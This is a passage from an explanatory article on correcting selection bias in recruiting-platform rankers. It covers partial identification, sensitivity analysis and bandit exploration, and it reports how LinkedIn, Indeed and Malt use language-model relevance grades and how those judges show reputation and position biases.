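*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) examines when such comparisons can reveal the rate for a whole group. The formula gives the exact rate if, among candidates with the same recorded features, recruiters' chances of contacting someone differ by an amount unrelated to that person's interest.

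The two recruiters above could meet this condition. Suppose the strict recruiter contacts 20% of the ready people in group B and none of the others, while the lenient one contacts 30% of the ready people and 10% of the others. The 100 extra people the lenient recruiter contacts are then half ready and half not, like the group as a whole, so their rate of 30% is also the group's. If the lenient recruiter had instead contacted 200 people, all of them ready, the formula would have given 40%. The platform can't tell these cases apart without knowing who is ready.

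Heckman's correction would do worse here. It estimates a response rate of only 15% for the whole group from the rates of 40% and 35%, because it uses a normal curve to extend the decline to the other 800 people.

Chen, Li and Mao consider the condition for an exact answer too strong for many applications, so they also calculate the range of rates consistent with the data, an approach called *partial identification*. As before, the lower limit for each recruiter is the rate if nobody the recruiter passed over would have responded positively, and the upper limit is the rate if everybody would have. The range is 4% to 94% for the strict recruiter and 7% to 87% for the lenient one. With random assignment, the true rate must fall within both ranges, so it is between 7% and 87%.

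The calculation doesn't require recruiters to order candidates the same way, but it does assume that their messages work equally well. The range is wide mainly because even the lenient recruiter left 80% of people uncontacted. If engineers are confident that every candidate's chance of responding positively is between 10% and 50%, the range narrows to 15% to 47%. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) also derives ranges without assuming a common ordering and studies other assumptions that can narrow them.

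Chen, Li and Mao train a model on these ranges by minimizing the number of mistakes it would make in the worst case. For a yes-or-no outcome, they give each candidate a provisional label and a weight. The label is "yes" if the midpoint of the range is above 50% and "no" if it is below. A range of 7% to 87% has a midpoint of 47%, so the candidate gets the label "no" with a weight of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

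Researchers tested the method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, hiding some of the outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. The information that only the officers had was the part of each outcome that a model couldn't predict from the recorded features. Propensity weighting was about as accurate as no correction. Training on the ranges was more accurate than either, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on their extra information. It was also more accurate than training on the exact formula in simulations where the formula was valid, probably because the formula divides one noisy estimate by another.

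These results are encouraging, but a recruiting platform would have to adapt the method. It sorts people into "yes" and "no", whereas a recruiter needs a ranking. If most candidates are unlikely to respond positively, a model that minimizes mistakes could label nearly all of them "no". The simulated officers also had no influence on whether borrowers repaid, so the experiment didn't test what happens when recruiters write different messages.

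Information about uncontacted people can narrow the range further. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) discusses *proxy outcomes*, such as whether a rejected mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. A recruiting platform could use whether a candidate applied for a similar job on their own initiative. Suppose this proxy matches the recruiter's result for 80% of contacted people, and 10% of uncontacted people applied for such a job. If the match rate is the same for uncontacted people, between 10% and 30% of them would respond positively to a recruiter. For the strict recruiter's data, the range for the whole group would then be 13% to 31%.

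### How strong would hidden information have to be?

Platforms without a suitable instrument or proxy can still use *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how strong hidden information would have to be to overturn a conclusion. One version described by Rambachan and colleagues compares the response rates of contacted and uncontacted people with the same recorded features. If r is the rate among contacted people, e is the contact propensity, and uncontacted people would respond at Γ times the rate r, the overall rate is

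r × [e + (1 − e) × Γ]

In the running example, 30% of contacted people in group A and 40% in group B respond positively, so group B appears more interested. The table shows the overall rates for different values of Γ.

| Γ | Group A, 20% contacted | Group B, 10% contacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.72 | 23% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.17 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 6% | 4% |

The top row is the estimate from the contacts-only label, and the bottom row is from the all-impressions label. If hidden information affected both groups equally, Γ would have to fall to 0.17 before group B's lead disappeared. But if recruiters used hidden information only for group B, as they did in the example, group A would stay at 30%, and a Γ of 0.72 for group B would be enough to erase the lead. The conclusion is therefore much more sensitive to a difference in how recruiters treated the two groups than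 to hidden information that affected both equally.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded about a third of them. A model's mean squared error was 24% higher for funded applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. This difference could disappear among all applicants only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. By another measure of accuracy, the two income groups barely differed even among funded applicants.

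Engineers can also train a model to do well across a range of assumptions. Li describes an earlier method, the Robust Deconfounder, that allows each propensity weight to vary within limits and minimizes the error under the worst weights. In the example with an estimated weight of 10 and correct weights of 6.7 and 20, limits of half and double the estimate would run from 5 to 20 and include both correct weights. Li's own method sets separate limits for each pair of user and item, and it outperformed existing methods on three real datasets. It assumes that hidden information has little effect where recorded features predict selection well. That assumption could produce misleading limits in recruiting, where contact may be hard to predict merely because recruiters' workloads vary.

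The records cannshow whether a Γ of 0.72 is realistic, but engineers could compare it with the effect of a recorded feature. They could hide one feature, such as candidates' stated job preferences, and measure how much it contributes to the difference in predicted response between contacted and uncontacted people. If job preferences alone would make Γ about 0.95, unrecorded information would have to matter several times as much to erase group B's lead.

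## Showing candidates the model would have passed over

To find out how strong hidden information is, a platform needs responses from people recruiters would normally pass over. In the running example, messaging 400 randomly chosen uncontacted people in group B would give the response rate for the group's uncontacted people to within about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 29%, which would erase the group's apparent lead, from one of 40%.

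Choosing candidates at random solves both problems that reweighting can't. Hidden information can't influence a random choice, so the people chosen don't differ systematically from the rest. Random choice can also include people whom recruiters never contact, such as the long-unemployed bookkeepers. Fifty messages to randomly chosen members of this group would bring two or three positive responses if 5% were interested, and about 30 if 60% were.

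A lottery over the whole database would waste most of its messages on people like the carpenters, who clearly don't suit a bookkeeping job. *Exploration* is usually more selective. It means showing recruiters candidates whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, to learn their actual outcomes. LinkedIn's shuffled searches were a simple form of exploration, limited to the old ranker's top 100.

### Ranking by the upper confidence bound

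Statisticians study this problem as a *contextual bandit*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, with some information about each (the context), and sees results only for the options they chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns how well a machine pays only by playing it. Choosing the option with the best record is called exploitation. A gambler who only exploits may abandon a machine after two unlucky results and never learn that it pays better than the rest.

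A common solution is to rank options by an *upper confidence bound*:

score(x) = p(x) + α × s(x)

Here p(x) is the estimated rate of positive responses among people with features x, s(x) measures the uncertainty of that estimate, and α determines how much the uncertainty counts. If α is 0, this is an ordinary ranking by p(x). In the table, s(x) is the standard error and α is 1.96, so the score is the top of a 95% confidence interval.

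| Candidate | Similar people contacted | Positive responses | Estimated rate | Standard error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper in steady work | 400 | 120 | 30% | 2.3 points | 34.5% |
| Bookkeeper returning after a long break | 25 | 6 | 24% | 8.5 points | 40.7% |

An ordinary ranker would put the bookkeeper in steady work first. The upper confidence bound puts the returning bookkeeper first because the true rate for people like her could plausibly be much higher than 24%. If recruiters contacted 375 more people like her and the rate stayed at 24%, her score would fall to 28.2% and she would drop to second place.

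This rule works against lock-in because it errs towards overestimates, which new responses correct, instead of underestimates, which can last indefinitely.

### A simulation with one firm's job applications

*Hiring as Exploration*, by the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, applies this rule to recruitment. They first circulated it as a working paper in 2020, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026. It uses 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

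The economists compared two algorithms. Both used logistic regression to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and both learned only from people who had been interviewed, much as a contacts-only model does. The supervised algorithm ranked applicants by this prediction. The exploration algorithm added a bonus of 1.96 × B(x), where

B(x) = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

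In this formula, x lists the applicant's features as numbers, x̄ is the average applicant, and V is the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over everyone in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average, especially in features that vary little in the training data. For a single rare feature that someone either has or lacks, B is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the training data who have it, so quadrupling n halves the bonus.

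The initial training data came from 2016 and 2017 and included 2,617 interviews. The economists then ran both algorithms on the 39,947 later applications in batches of 100, retraining after each batch. Each algorithm selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who selected the applicants | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
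| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, so the supervised algorithm selected them at about a third of their share of the pool and the exploration algorithm at nearly twice their share. The economists hadn't set a diversity target. Black and Hispanic applicants got slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the data and partly because they more often had other unusual features.

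The bonus favors unusual applicants, who aren't necessarily disadvantaged, so the results depend on which features the algorithm uses. When the economists removed race, ethnicity and gender, the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic fell to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Many applicants were Asian, so including race had lowered Asian applicants' bonuses. Without it, their less common education and work histories made them look more distinctive.

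Both algorithms seem to have selected better applicants than the recruiters, so most of the improvement probably came from better prediction rather than exploration. The exploration algorithm's estimated hiring rate was 5 points below the supervised algorithm's. This could be a short-term effect of selecting applicants with uncertain prospects, although the two rates were almost the same by the end of the period.

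### How far to trust the hiring rates

The company's records don't show whether it would have hired the applicants it didn't interview. The economists dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways.

They began with the applicants the company had interviewed, whose outcomes they knew. They ranked these people by each algorithm's score and by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The company hired 16.6% of the applicants who were in the top half by the exploration score but not by the recruiters' preferences, and 6.3% of those for whom the reverse was true.

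The economists used inverse propensity weighting to estimate the rates for everyone the algorithms selected (32% and 27% in the table). This method assumes that recruiters had no important information that the algorithms lacked. That's more plausible here than in most recruiting, because the recruiters never met the applicants and mostly saw the same standardized fields as the algorithms. They did see some extra detail, such as a university's name, when the algorithms had only its rank and location.

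The company also assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others, so the economists could study applicants who got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with above-median exploration scores and 6.3% of those with lower scores. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evidence on diversity is clearer for the supervised algorithm. Of the applicants it scored high, 4.5% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those it scored low.

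Random assignment also allowed a check on the weighting. Applicants whom strict screeners let through were no more likely to be hired than those let through by lenient screeners, and perhaps slightly less likely. If screeners had used hidden information to pick the best applicants, the strict screeners' choices should have been hired more often. This result supports the 27% and 32% figures, although the same pattern could appear if the strict screeners were also the worse judges.

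A more serious limitation is that the study was a simulation on old records, and neither algorithm decided who got an interview. When an algorithm selected someone the company hadn't interviewed, there was no outcome to add to its training data. In the economists' example, an algorithm selects 50 theatre graduates, but the recruiters interviewed only five of them. A live system would learn from all 50, while the simulated one learns only from those five, so its estimate for theatre graduates stays uncertain and it keeps selecting them. If the recruiters picked the five best, the algorithm also overestimates the other 45.

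The economists saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months. The real data therefore show whom an exploring algorithm would select, but not whether exploration leads to better choices later. The evidence on learning comes from artificial changes to the data. When the economists gradually raised one group's quality until the company would have hired every member it interviewed, the exploration algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised one. When they lowered a minority group's quality instead, the exploration algorithm selected far fewer people from that group. Real changes in applicants' quality are unlikely to be so extreme.

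### What changes when a recruiter can say no

An employer can learn about an unusual applicant by inviting them to an interview, but a platform can usually only show an unusual candidate to a recruiter. The recruiter may scroll past, and the candidate may not reply if contacted. Jobindex recruiters contact about 22% of the people they view, and 29% of those contacted reply at all. At those rates, 100 exploratory impressions would produce about six replies, three of them positive.

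Impressions would probably lead to fewer contacts for the people a platform most needs to learn about. Recruiters contact only 1% of group C, so the platform would need 10,000 impressions to get 100 contacts. Extra impressions also don't remove hidden information, because recruiters still choose whom to contact. The limit on the simulation in *Hiring as Exploration* is therefore normal in outreach, where an algorithm proposes people and the training data include outcomes only for those a recruiter also chose.

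If the uncertainty falls only when someone is contacted, the upper confidence bound will keep people whom recruiters always ignore at the top of the list, because their bonuses stay large. Engineers could count each ignored impression as a failure, but that would bring back the flaw in the all-impressions label. A better solution is to estimate contact and response separately, each with its own uncertainty. After a few hundred ignored impressions, the estimated chance that recruiters contact these candidates would be low, with little uncertainty, but the chance that the candidates would respond if contacted would still be uncertain.

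Delays make this harder because the platform may show many similar people before the first replies arrive. Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn to Match* that bandit models of matching markets usually assume immediate feedback. Their simulated market has delays, and an interview provides information only if both sides agree to it. Participants who learned independently matched better overall than those using a bandit method with coordinated exploration, but they lost more from not knowing enough about each other. Recruiters who explore separately might similarly leave gaps in knowledge that a platform could fill by coordinating them.

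The most reliable way to get outcomes would be to explore contacts as well as impressions. Jobindex could ask recruiters to reserve two contacts per job for candidates drawn at random from those who meet the job's basic requirements. Over the 58,765 jobs that Kaya and Bogers analysed, this would have produced about 117,500 random contacts and, at the usual reply rate, about 33,500 replies. Recruiters would need to send these messages even when they disagreed with the choice. Otherwise, information hidden from the model would again affect who was contacted.

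### Experiments on job platforms

Two recent experiments changed who or what a job platform showed, though neither aimed to reduce a model's uncertainty. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a change to the candidate rankings on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese platform where recruiters message candidates about jobs. The platform normally ranks candidates by the probability that a recruiter will message them multiplied by the probability that they will reply. Candidates who received few messages were more likely to leave, so the researchers raised the scores of people who had recently received fewer than three:

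new score = old score + β × γⁿ

The constant β sets the size of the boost, and n is the number of times the candidate has already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists. The constant γ makes the boost shrink as n grows, so a candidate whom recruiters keep ignoring doesn't stay at the top indefinitely. Candidates whose old score was below a cut-off got no boost.

The experiment ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. Candidates shown to recruiters with the new ranking had 4.3% lower odds of leaving the platform, and the number of matches was 5.4% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Many candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups, which would tend to hide an effect. The analysis also included only candidates who had been shown to a recruiter, and the boost influenced which candidates were shown. The researchers adjusted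 for 14 earlier characteristics, but this may not have removed every difference.

Ute and colleagues didn't check whether the boosted candidates received more messages, so it's unclear how much new training data the boost would provide. The boost also targets a different group than an upper confidence bound would. Someone may have received no messages because the model has plenty of data on similar people and correctly gives them a low score. Showing them to more recruiters might persuade them to stay, but it would do little to improve the model.

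The other experiment was at Timee, the platform for short-term work. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* reports that a full-scale rollout of a new recommender increased matches and reduced the share of job postings with very few recommendations. Workers were more likely to save a posting they saw, mainly because the platform repeated the same postings less often. This suggests that spreading exposure needn't reduce matches, at least when the old system was repetitive. But workers choosing a day's shift can act on a recommendation themselves, while a candidate shown for exploration on Wantedly has to wait for a recruiter.

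Bandit algorithms may still be rare in hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* reviewed industry surveys, the latest from 2020, and found no reports of firms using such algorithms.

### Who bears the cost

The recruiter who sees a candidate shown for exploration bears most of the immediate loss, while much of the benefit goes to other recruiters who later use a better model. Suppose a Jobindex recruiter reserves two of 23 contacts for exploration, and 5% of the people in those places respond positively instead of the usual 15%. The recruiter loses an average of 0.2 positive responses per job, about 6% of the total. This loss is modest, but it would be proportionally larger for a recruiter who contacts only five people. Recruiters might also distrust the list and use it less often, which would give the platform fewer opportunities to explore.

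A consultant at a staffing agency risks their reputation by proposing an unusual candidate. The client may conclude that the consultant misunderstood the job, and the agency can't easily explain that it proposed the candidate to collect data.

Economists have studied a similar problem with inexperienced workers. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that employers hire too few of them because the first employer pays to discover a worker's ability, but the worker gets the benefit if other employers can see that information. To test this, she hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and published either detailed or brief evaluations of their work. Both being hired and receiving a more detailed evaluation substantially improved workers' later employment. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the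 experiment.

A recruiting platform is better placed than a single employer to bear the burden of exploration, because all its recruiters use the same model. It can also spread that burden by exploring a little on every job. But the candidates it shows for exploration may gain little beyond one message, because a reply to a recruiter mainly helps the model assess other people with similar features. Pallais, in contrast, published information about particular workers, who then found more work.

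Exploration can also harm candidates. Each candidate shown for exploration takes a place from someone the model scored higher, who may be just as interested and better suited to the job. The candidate shown may also spend time on a job the employer was unlikely to offer them. A minimum standard of fit reduces these harms, but if engineers base it on the old model's scores, as Wantedly did, recruiters still won't see the people whom the model most underestimates.

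### Re-ranking for representation

LinkedIn's re-ranking for gender balance also shows recruiters people whom the model would have placed lower. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* describes the algorithm, DetGreedy, which fills the list one place at a time. If a group makes up a share p of the matching candidates, the first k places should contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. At each place, the algorithm does one of two things:

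- If any group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
- Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

If women are 30% of the matching candidates, at least one must appear in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first ten. The method always works with two or three groups, but with four or more, several groups can need the same place.

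In LinkedIn's live test, re-ranking nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results and did not significantly change business measures. LinkedIn then introduced re-ranking for all Recruiter users, but Behzad and colleagues later found that women were under-represented on the first page.

Re-ranking can prevent lock-in for any group the platform chooses to balance. In the version of the running example where recruiters see only the top of the list, group B disappears after the first retraining. If the platform gave each group half the places, recruiters would still see 1,000 people from group B in each round, contact 100 and get 30 positive responses. The feedback loop could no longer increase group A's share of impressions.

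But re-ranking doesn't change whom recruiters contact, so the all-impressions label would still give scores of 6% and 3%. Each time the model was retrained, it would reproduce the recruiters' preference and the re-ranking would have to compensate again. The highest-scoring people also still come first within each group, so balancing the list by gender does little for women returning from long career breaks if the model ranks them below other women. An upper confidence bound could move them up the list without anyone identifying them as a group in advance, provided their features were in the data.

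A strict quota can also lower the quality of the selection. When *Hiring as Exploration* required the supervised algorithm to select applicants in proportion to their group's share of the pool, its estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. The paper attributes the drop to the algorithm having to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. Each batch also had only five or six places, so one place was nearly a fifth of the total, more than these groups' 13% share of applicants. LinkedIn's re-ranking is less restrictive because it can choose from everyone who matches a search, often thousands of people.

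### Recruiters' own searches

Recruiters also provide new data when they find candidates without the model. At Jobindex, they ignored the recommended list for 21,695 jobs, which would account for roughly 500,000 contacts if those jobs had the average number. For other jobs, recruiters looked at the list and then searched by hand, and women made up a larger share of the contacts from these searches than of those from the list. Training on both sources would therefore give the model a larger share of examples of women than training on the list alone.

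Contacts that recruiters find through their own searches cost the platform nothing extra, and recruiters choose these candidates because they expect the contact to be useful. Engineers should record whether each contact came from the list or a search, and what score the model would have given. Suppose recruiters found 200 people by hand whom the model scored at 5%, and 40 of them (20%) responded positively. The model clearly underestimated those 200. It may not have underestimated everyone with the same features, though, because recruiters could have picked these 200 using information the model didn't have.

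Manual searches also miss some people, such as those whose CVs lack the recruiter's keywords. A recruiter who avoids long-unemployed people can do so as easily in a search as on a list. Manual searches therefore help most with people whom recruiters value but the model ranks low. Exploration is still necessary for people whom the model ranks low and recruiters overlook.

This source of data may shrink as rankers improve and recruiters search less on their own. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was good. He described the recruiters as "falling asleep at the wheel". A platform could preserve some independent data by hiding the model's suggestions for a random sample of jobs. If Jobindex had done this for 5% of the jobs in the study, recruiters would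 have made about 67,000 contacts without seeing the suggestions and received about 19,000 replies.

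## Replacing responses with judgements of fit

Exploration and recruiters' own searches produce new labels only when someone contacts a candidate. A *relevance grade* is a judgement of how well a candidate fits a job, which a person or a language model makes by reading the CV and the job description. Because grading requires no contact, a platform can grade people no recruiter has ever seen, including the long-unemployed bookkeepers.

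Grades can also help where records of contacts are ambiguous. In the earlier examples, recruiters were wrong to neglect group B and right to neglect shop managers, and no single weight on the recruiter's judgement suited both cases. Suppose a language model grades the CVs and rates 80% of groups A and B suitable for a bookkeeping job, but 2% of shop managers. Multiplying the share rated suitable by the response rate among contacted people gives 80% × 30%, or 24%, for both groups. For shop managers, it gives 2% × 60%, or 1.2%, despite their higher response rate.

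The response rates in this calculation still come from people recruiters chose, so hidden information can distort those rates. The grade replaces the recruiter's choice only as evidence of fit, and the calculation works only if the grades are right.

### How LinkedIn grades search results

*SAGE* (Le, Lu et al., 2026) describes how LinkedIn grades results in its search engines. Its product team writes a policy defining a good result and grades a few hundred examples by hand. A language model, which LinkedIn calls a judge, then applies the policy to new results. It scores attributes such as job title, company and location separately, and a formula combines the scores into a grade from 0 to 4. The search engine counts grades of 3 and 4 as good matches and suppresses results graded 0 or 1.

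LinkedIn measured the judge's agreement with its experts by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For searches for people, kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.77 as the team corrected the policy and its own grades. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.83. Some of the corrections came from the judge, which often found evidence in long profiles that human reviewers had overlooked.

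The original judge, OpenAI's o3 model, was too expensive to use at scale, so LinkedIn trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce its grades at about 1/92 of the cost. This smaller judge can grade tens of millions of results a day. Its kappa with the experts was 0.73 for people and 0.72 for jobs. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.77 for the smaller judge, but Le and colleagues report that figure for the original judge in their detailed results.

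Borisyuk and colleagues used the smaller judge to train the rankers for Job Search, where members look for vacancies, and People Search, where they look for other members. For Job Search, they increased the number of graded pairs of queries and results from 200,000 to 8 million. For People Search, they increased it tenfold. Beyond that, more data did not improve relevance.

The training data included both randomly drawn results and results the search engine had ranked highly. Unlike Randstad, which labelled random résumés 0, LinkedIn has its judge grade each random result. If the same method were used for recruiting, a suitable bookkeeper drawn at random would get a high grade, and adding more random people to the training data wouldn't bring back the penalty for groups that recruiters rarely contact.

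### How behaviour comes back in

LinkedIn used both grades and members' actions. Borisyuk and colleagues trained one large model to reproduce the grades and another to predict actions such as applying for a job or messaging someone, then trained a smaller model to imitate both. The smaller model had 0.6 billion parameters before LinkedIn compressed it, and it re-ranks the top 250 search results.

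For People Search, the part that predicts actions uses people whom a searcher messaged as its positive examples for messaging, and others shown in the same search as negatives. Someone the searcher scrolled past therefore counts as a negative, a problem much like the one in LinkedIn's 2018 rankers. The inputs also include past impressions and clicks, so a person's earlier exposure can affect their score directly.

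Compared with LinkedIn's previous ranker, the new system reduced the share of poor matches in the top ten Job Search results by 46.9% and improved NDCG by 7.7%. In People Search, NDCG improved by over 10%. These measures depend on the judge's grades, so they partly measure how well the ranker learned to reproduce those grades. LinkedIn also reported that daily active users rose by more than 1.2%. That figure doesn't depend on the grades, but it is weak evidence of whether people found suitable jobs.

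Neither paper describes the ranker in LinkedIn Recruiter. Le and colleagues say LinkedIn has applied the framework to several search products, which may include Recruiter. Hiring Assistant also compares candidates with written qualifications, but that doesn't show whether Recruiter's ranker trains on those judgements or still learns mainly from recruiters' actions and InMail replies.

### Indeed's two grades

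*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for finding candidates at the job site Indeed. Indeed's sourcing platform had too little traffic to train an ordinary neural ranker, which in the team's experience needs millions of recorded interactions, so they used a language model to create the labels instead.

For each candidate and job, the language model judges how well the candidate meets the employer's requirements and how well the job matches the candidate's preferences or likely interests. A fixed rule combines the two judgements into a label from 1 to 5. The label is 5 if both matches are excellent and 1 if either is bad. For example, a bookkeeper who meets every requirement but wants to work only from home would get a 1 for an office job if the language model judged it a bad match for her.

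Indeed trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 of these pairs. The model gives a probability p(k) to each grade k, and the ranking score is the average grade:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If the model gives a candidate a 10% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, the candidate's score is 4.2. In tests, the model ranked a candidate labelled 5 above one labelled 1 in 88% of cases, but correctly ordered candidates one grade apart in only slightly more than 60%. It is therefore much better at excluding unsuitable people than at choosing among good ones.

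In a live experiment, Indeed randomly assigned employers to the new ranker or the existing one. The table shows the relative changes.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who poorly fit the employer's needs | −27.3% | −35% to −20% |
| Jobs that poorly fit the candidate's preferences | −19.7% | −27% to −13% |
| Share of reviewed candidates the employer kept | +7.07% | +5.0% to +9.1% |
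| Application rate | +5.68% | 0% to +11.0% |

The first two measures come from relevance labels, but employers themselves decided whom to keep, so the 7% increase is the best evidence that the new ranker found candidates employers preferred. The increase doesn't show that grades are better training data than responses, because the old ranker hadn't learned from responses either. The old ranker used a language model to check each requirement, added up the results with weights chosen by hand, and ignored candidates' preferences.

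### When outcomes override grades

When Indeed has observed an outcome for a candidate and job, that outcome takes precedence over the grades. This seems sensible, since what happened is usually better evidence than a language model's guess, although earlier rankings and choices helped determine which candidates have outcomes.

Wang and colleagues don't specify which outcomes count or how each one changes the label, and the effect could depend heavily on those details. In the running example, recruiters contact 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Suppose the language model gives everyone a 3. The table shows each group's average label under different rules.

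| Rule for observed outcomes | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Positive response becomes 5 | 3.12 | 3.06 |
| Positive response becomes 5, any other contact becomes 1 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Positive response becomes 5, everyone else shown becomes 1 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

The second and fourth rules favour group A, which recruiters contact more. The third favours group B, because most contacts don't lead to a positive response and group A receives more contacts. None of these differences reflects fit or interest. A platform could avoid them by keeping grades and outcomes as separate labels and training only the response model on outcomes.

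### Fit and willingness

Even an accurate grade doesn't show whether a candidate will reply, or whether they would do the job well if hired. LinkedIn deliberately excludes members' preferences from its judge's grades and handles them in other parts of the search engine. Indeed's second grade covers preferences, but it is a guess, based on the candidate's information, at what might appeal to them. A bookkeeper who started a new job last week may look like a perfect match on both grades and still not reply.

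Relevance can be a poor predictor of behaviour. Borisyuk and colleagues tested how well a model trained only on relevance predicted whom users of LinkedIn's People Search would message. Its AUC was 0.513, barely better than chance. A model trained on members' actions reached 0.833 using only the query and the profile. The text therefore contained plenty of information about who would be messaged, but the relevance score captured almost none of it.

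The gap is probably smaller in recruiting. People Search users may be looking for an old colleague or someone they met at a conference, whereas recruiters usually message people because they seem to fit a job. Still, the result is a good reason to predict responses separately instead of inferring them from a fit grade.

Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, has compared grades with past outcomes more directly. In *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade each freelancer's skills for a project from 0 to 1, to avoid learning the biases in Malt's records. They also added 265,000 graded pairs, all middling matches, from outside the records of past interactions.

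A check of Gemini's grades compared a ranker trained on past outcomes with the same ranker after further training on the grades. Judged against past outcomes, the share of unsuitable freelancers that the ranker correctly rejected rose from 5.8% to 20.8% after the further training, but the share of suitable freelancers it accepted fell from 98.4% to 91.2%. The share of freelancers at the top of the list who were suitable hardly changed, going from 81.1% to 80.8%. Much of the difference could therefore come from the ranker becoming stricter with everyone.

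This test used past outcomes as the correct answers, so it couldn't measure whether the grades identified good freelancers whom clients had overlooked. The grades also didn't clearly reduce bias. The difference in recall between women and men was 0.005 with historical labels and 0.010 with Gemini's grades. Both differences are very small, and Jouanneau and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

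### The judge's own biases

Language models don't necessarily assess candidates as recruiters do. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a comparison on real résumés in which GPT-4's ratings agreed only to a limited extent with recruiters'. Better prompts improved some of the correlations but didn't make the ratings interchangeable. The comparison doesn't show whose ratings were right. Still, a platform that switches from contacts to a language model's grades will probably see different candidates rise in its rankings, for reasons that may have nothing to do with removing recruiters' bias.

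Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, studied how a freelancer's characteristics affect Gemini 2.0 Flash's hiring ratings. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, varying each characteristic independently, and asked the model to rate the chance of hiring on a 10-point scale. The table shows how much the average score differed from that of a strong candidate who matched the project.

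| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic-sounding name | +0.001 |

A developer with exactly the right skills but no history on Malt therefore loses more points than an established developer with the wrong skills. Freelancers build a reputation by winning projects, and winning depends partly on whom the platform showed to clients and whom those clients chose. Past selection can therefore influence the grades even if no past outcome serves as a label. One completed project reduced the penalty by about half, so an early opportunity could affect how the model grades a freelancer for later projects.

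Engineers could remove information about reputation from the text before grading, or ask the model to grade skills alone. Hoffmann and colleagues asked for a hiring probability, so the model's estimates may have partly reflected whether clients would trust the freelancer. Removing everything that reflects past selection would be much harder with ordinary CVs, since every job on a CV reflects an employer's choice.

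Names had an average effect close to zero, but the effect varied with the rest of the profile. When the freelancer had an Arabic-sounding name, lacking a reputation lowered the score by an extra 0.068 points, while inexperience lowered it by 0.071 points less. These differences are small compared with the main effects. The model relied more on social and demographic characteristics in a further test where it ranked profiles side by side, so an audit of individual scores might miss a bias that appears in comparisons.

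When models compare candidates, the order of the candidates can also bias the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs. Each job had a basic résumé that met all the requirements, plus weaker and stronger versions. When comparing two résumés, the models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to win when it came last.

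LinkedIn and Indeed avoid this problem in their training labels by grading each pair of candidate and job separately. Malt gave Gemini twelve freelancers in each prompt, so their order could have affected the grades, even though the model scored each freelancer individually. Engineers who grade people in groups could grade each group several times in a shuffled order and average the results.

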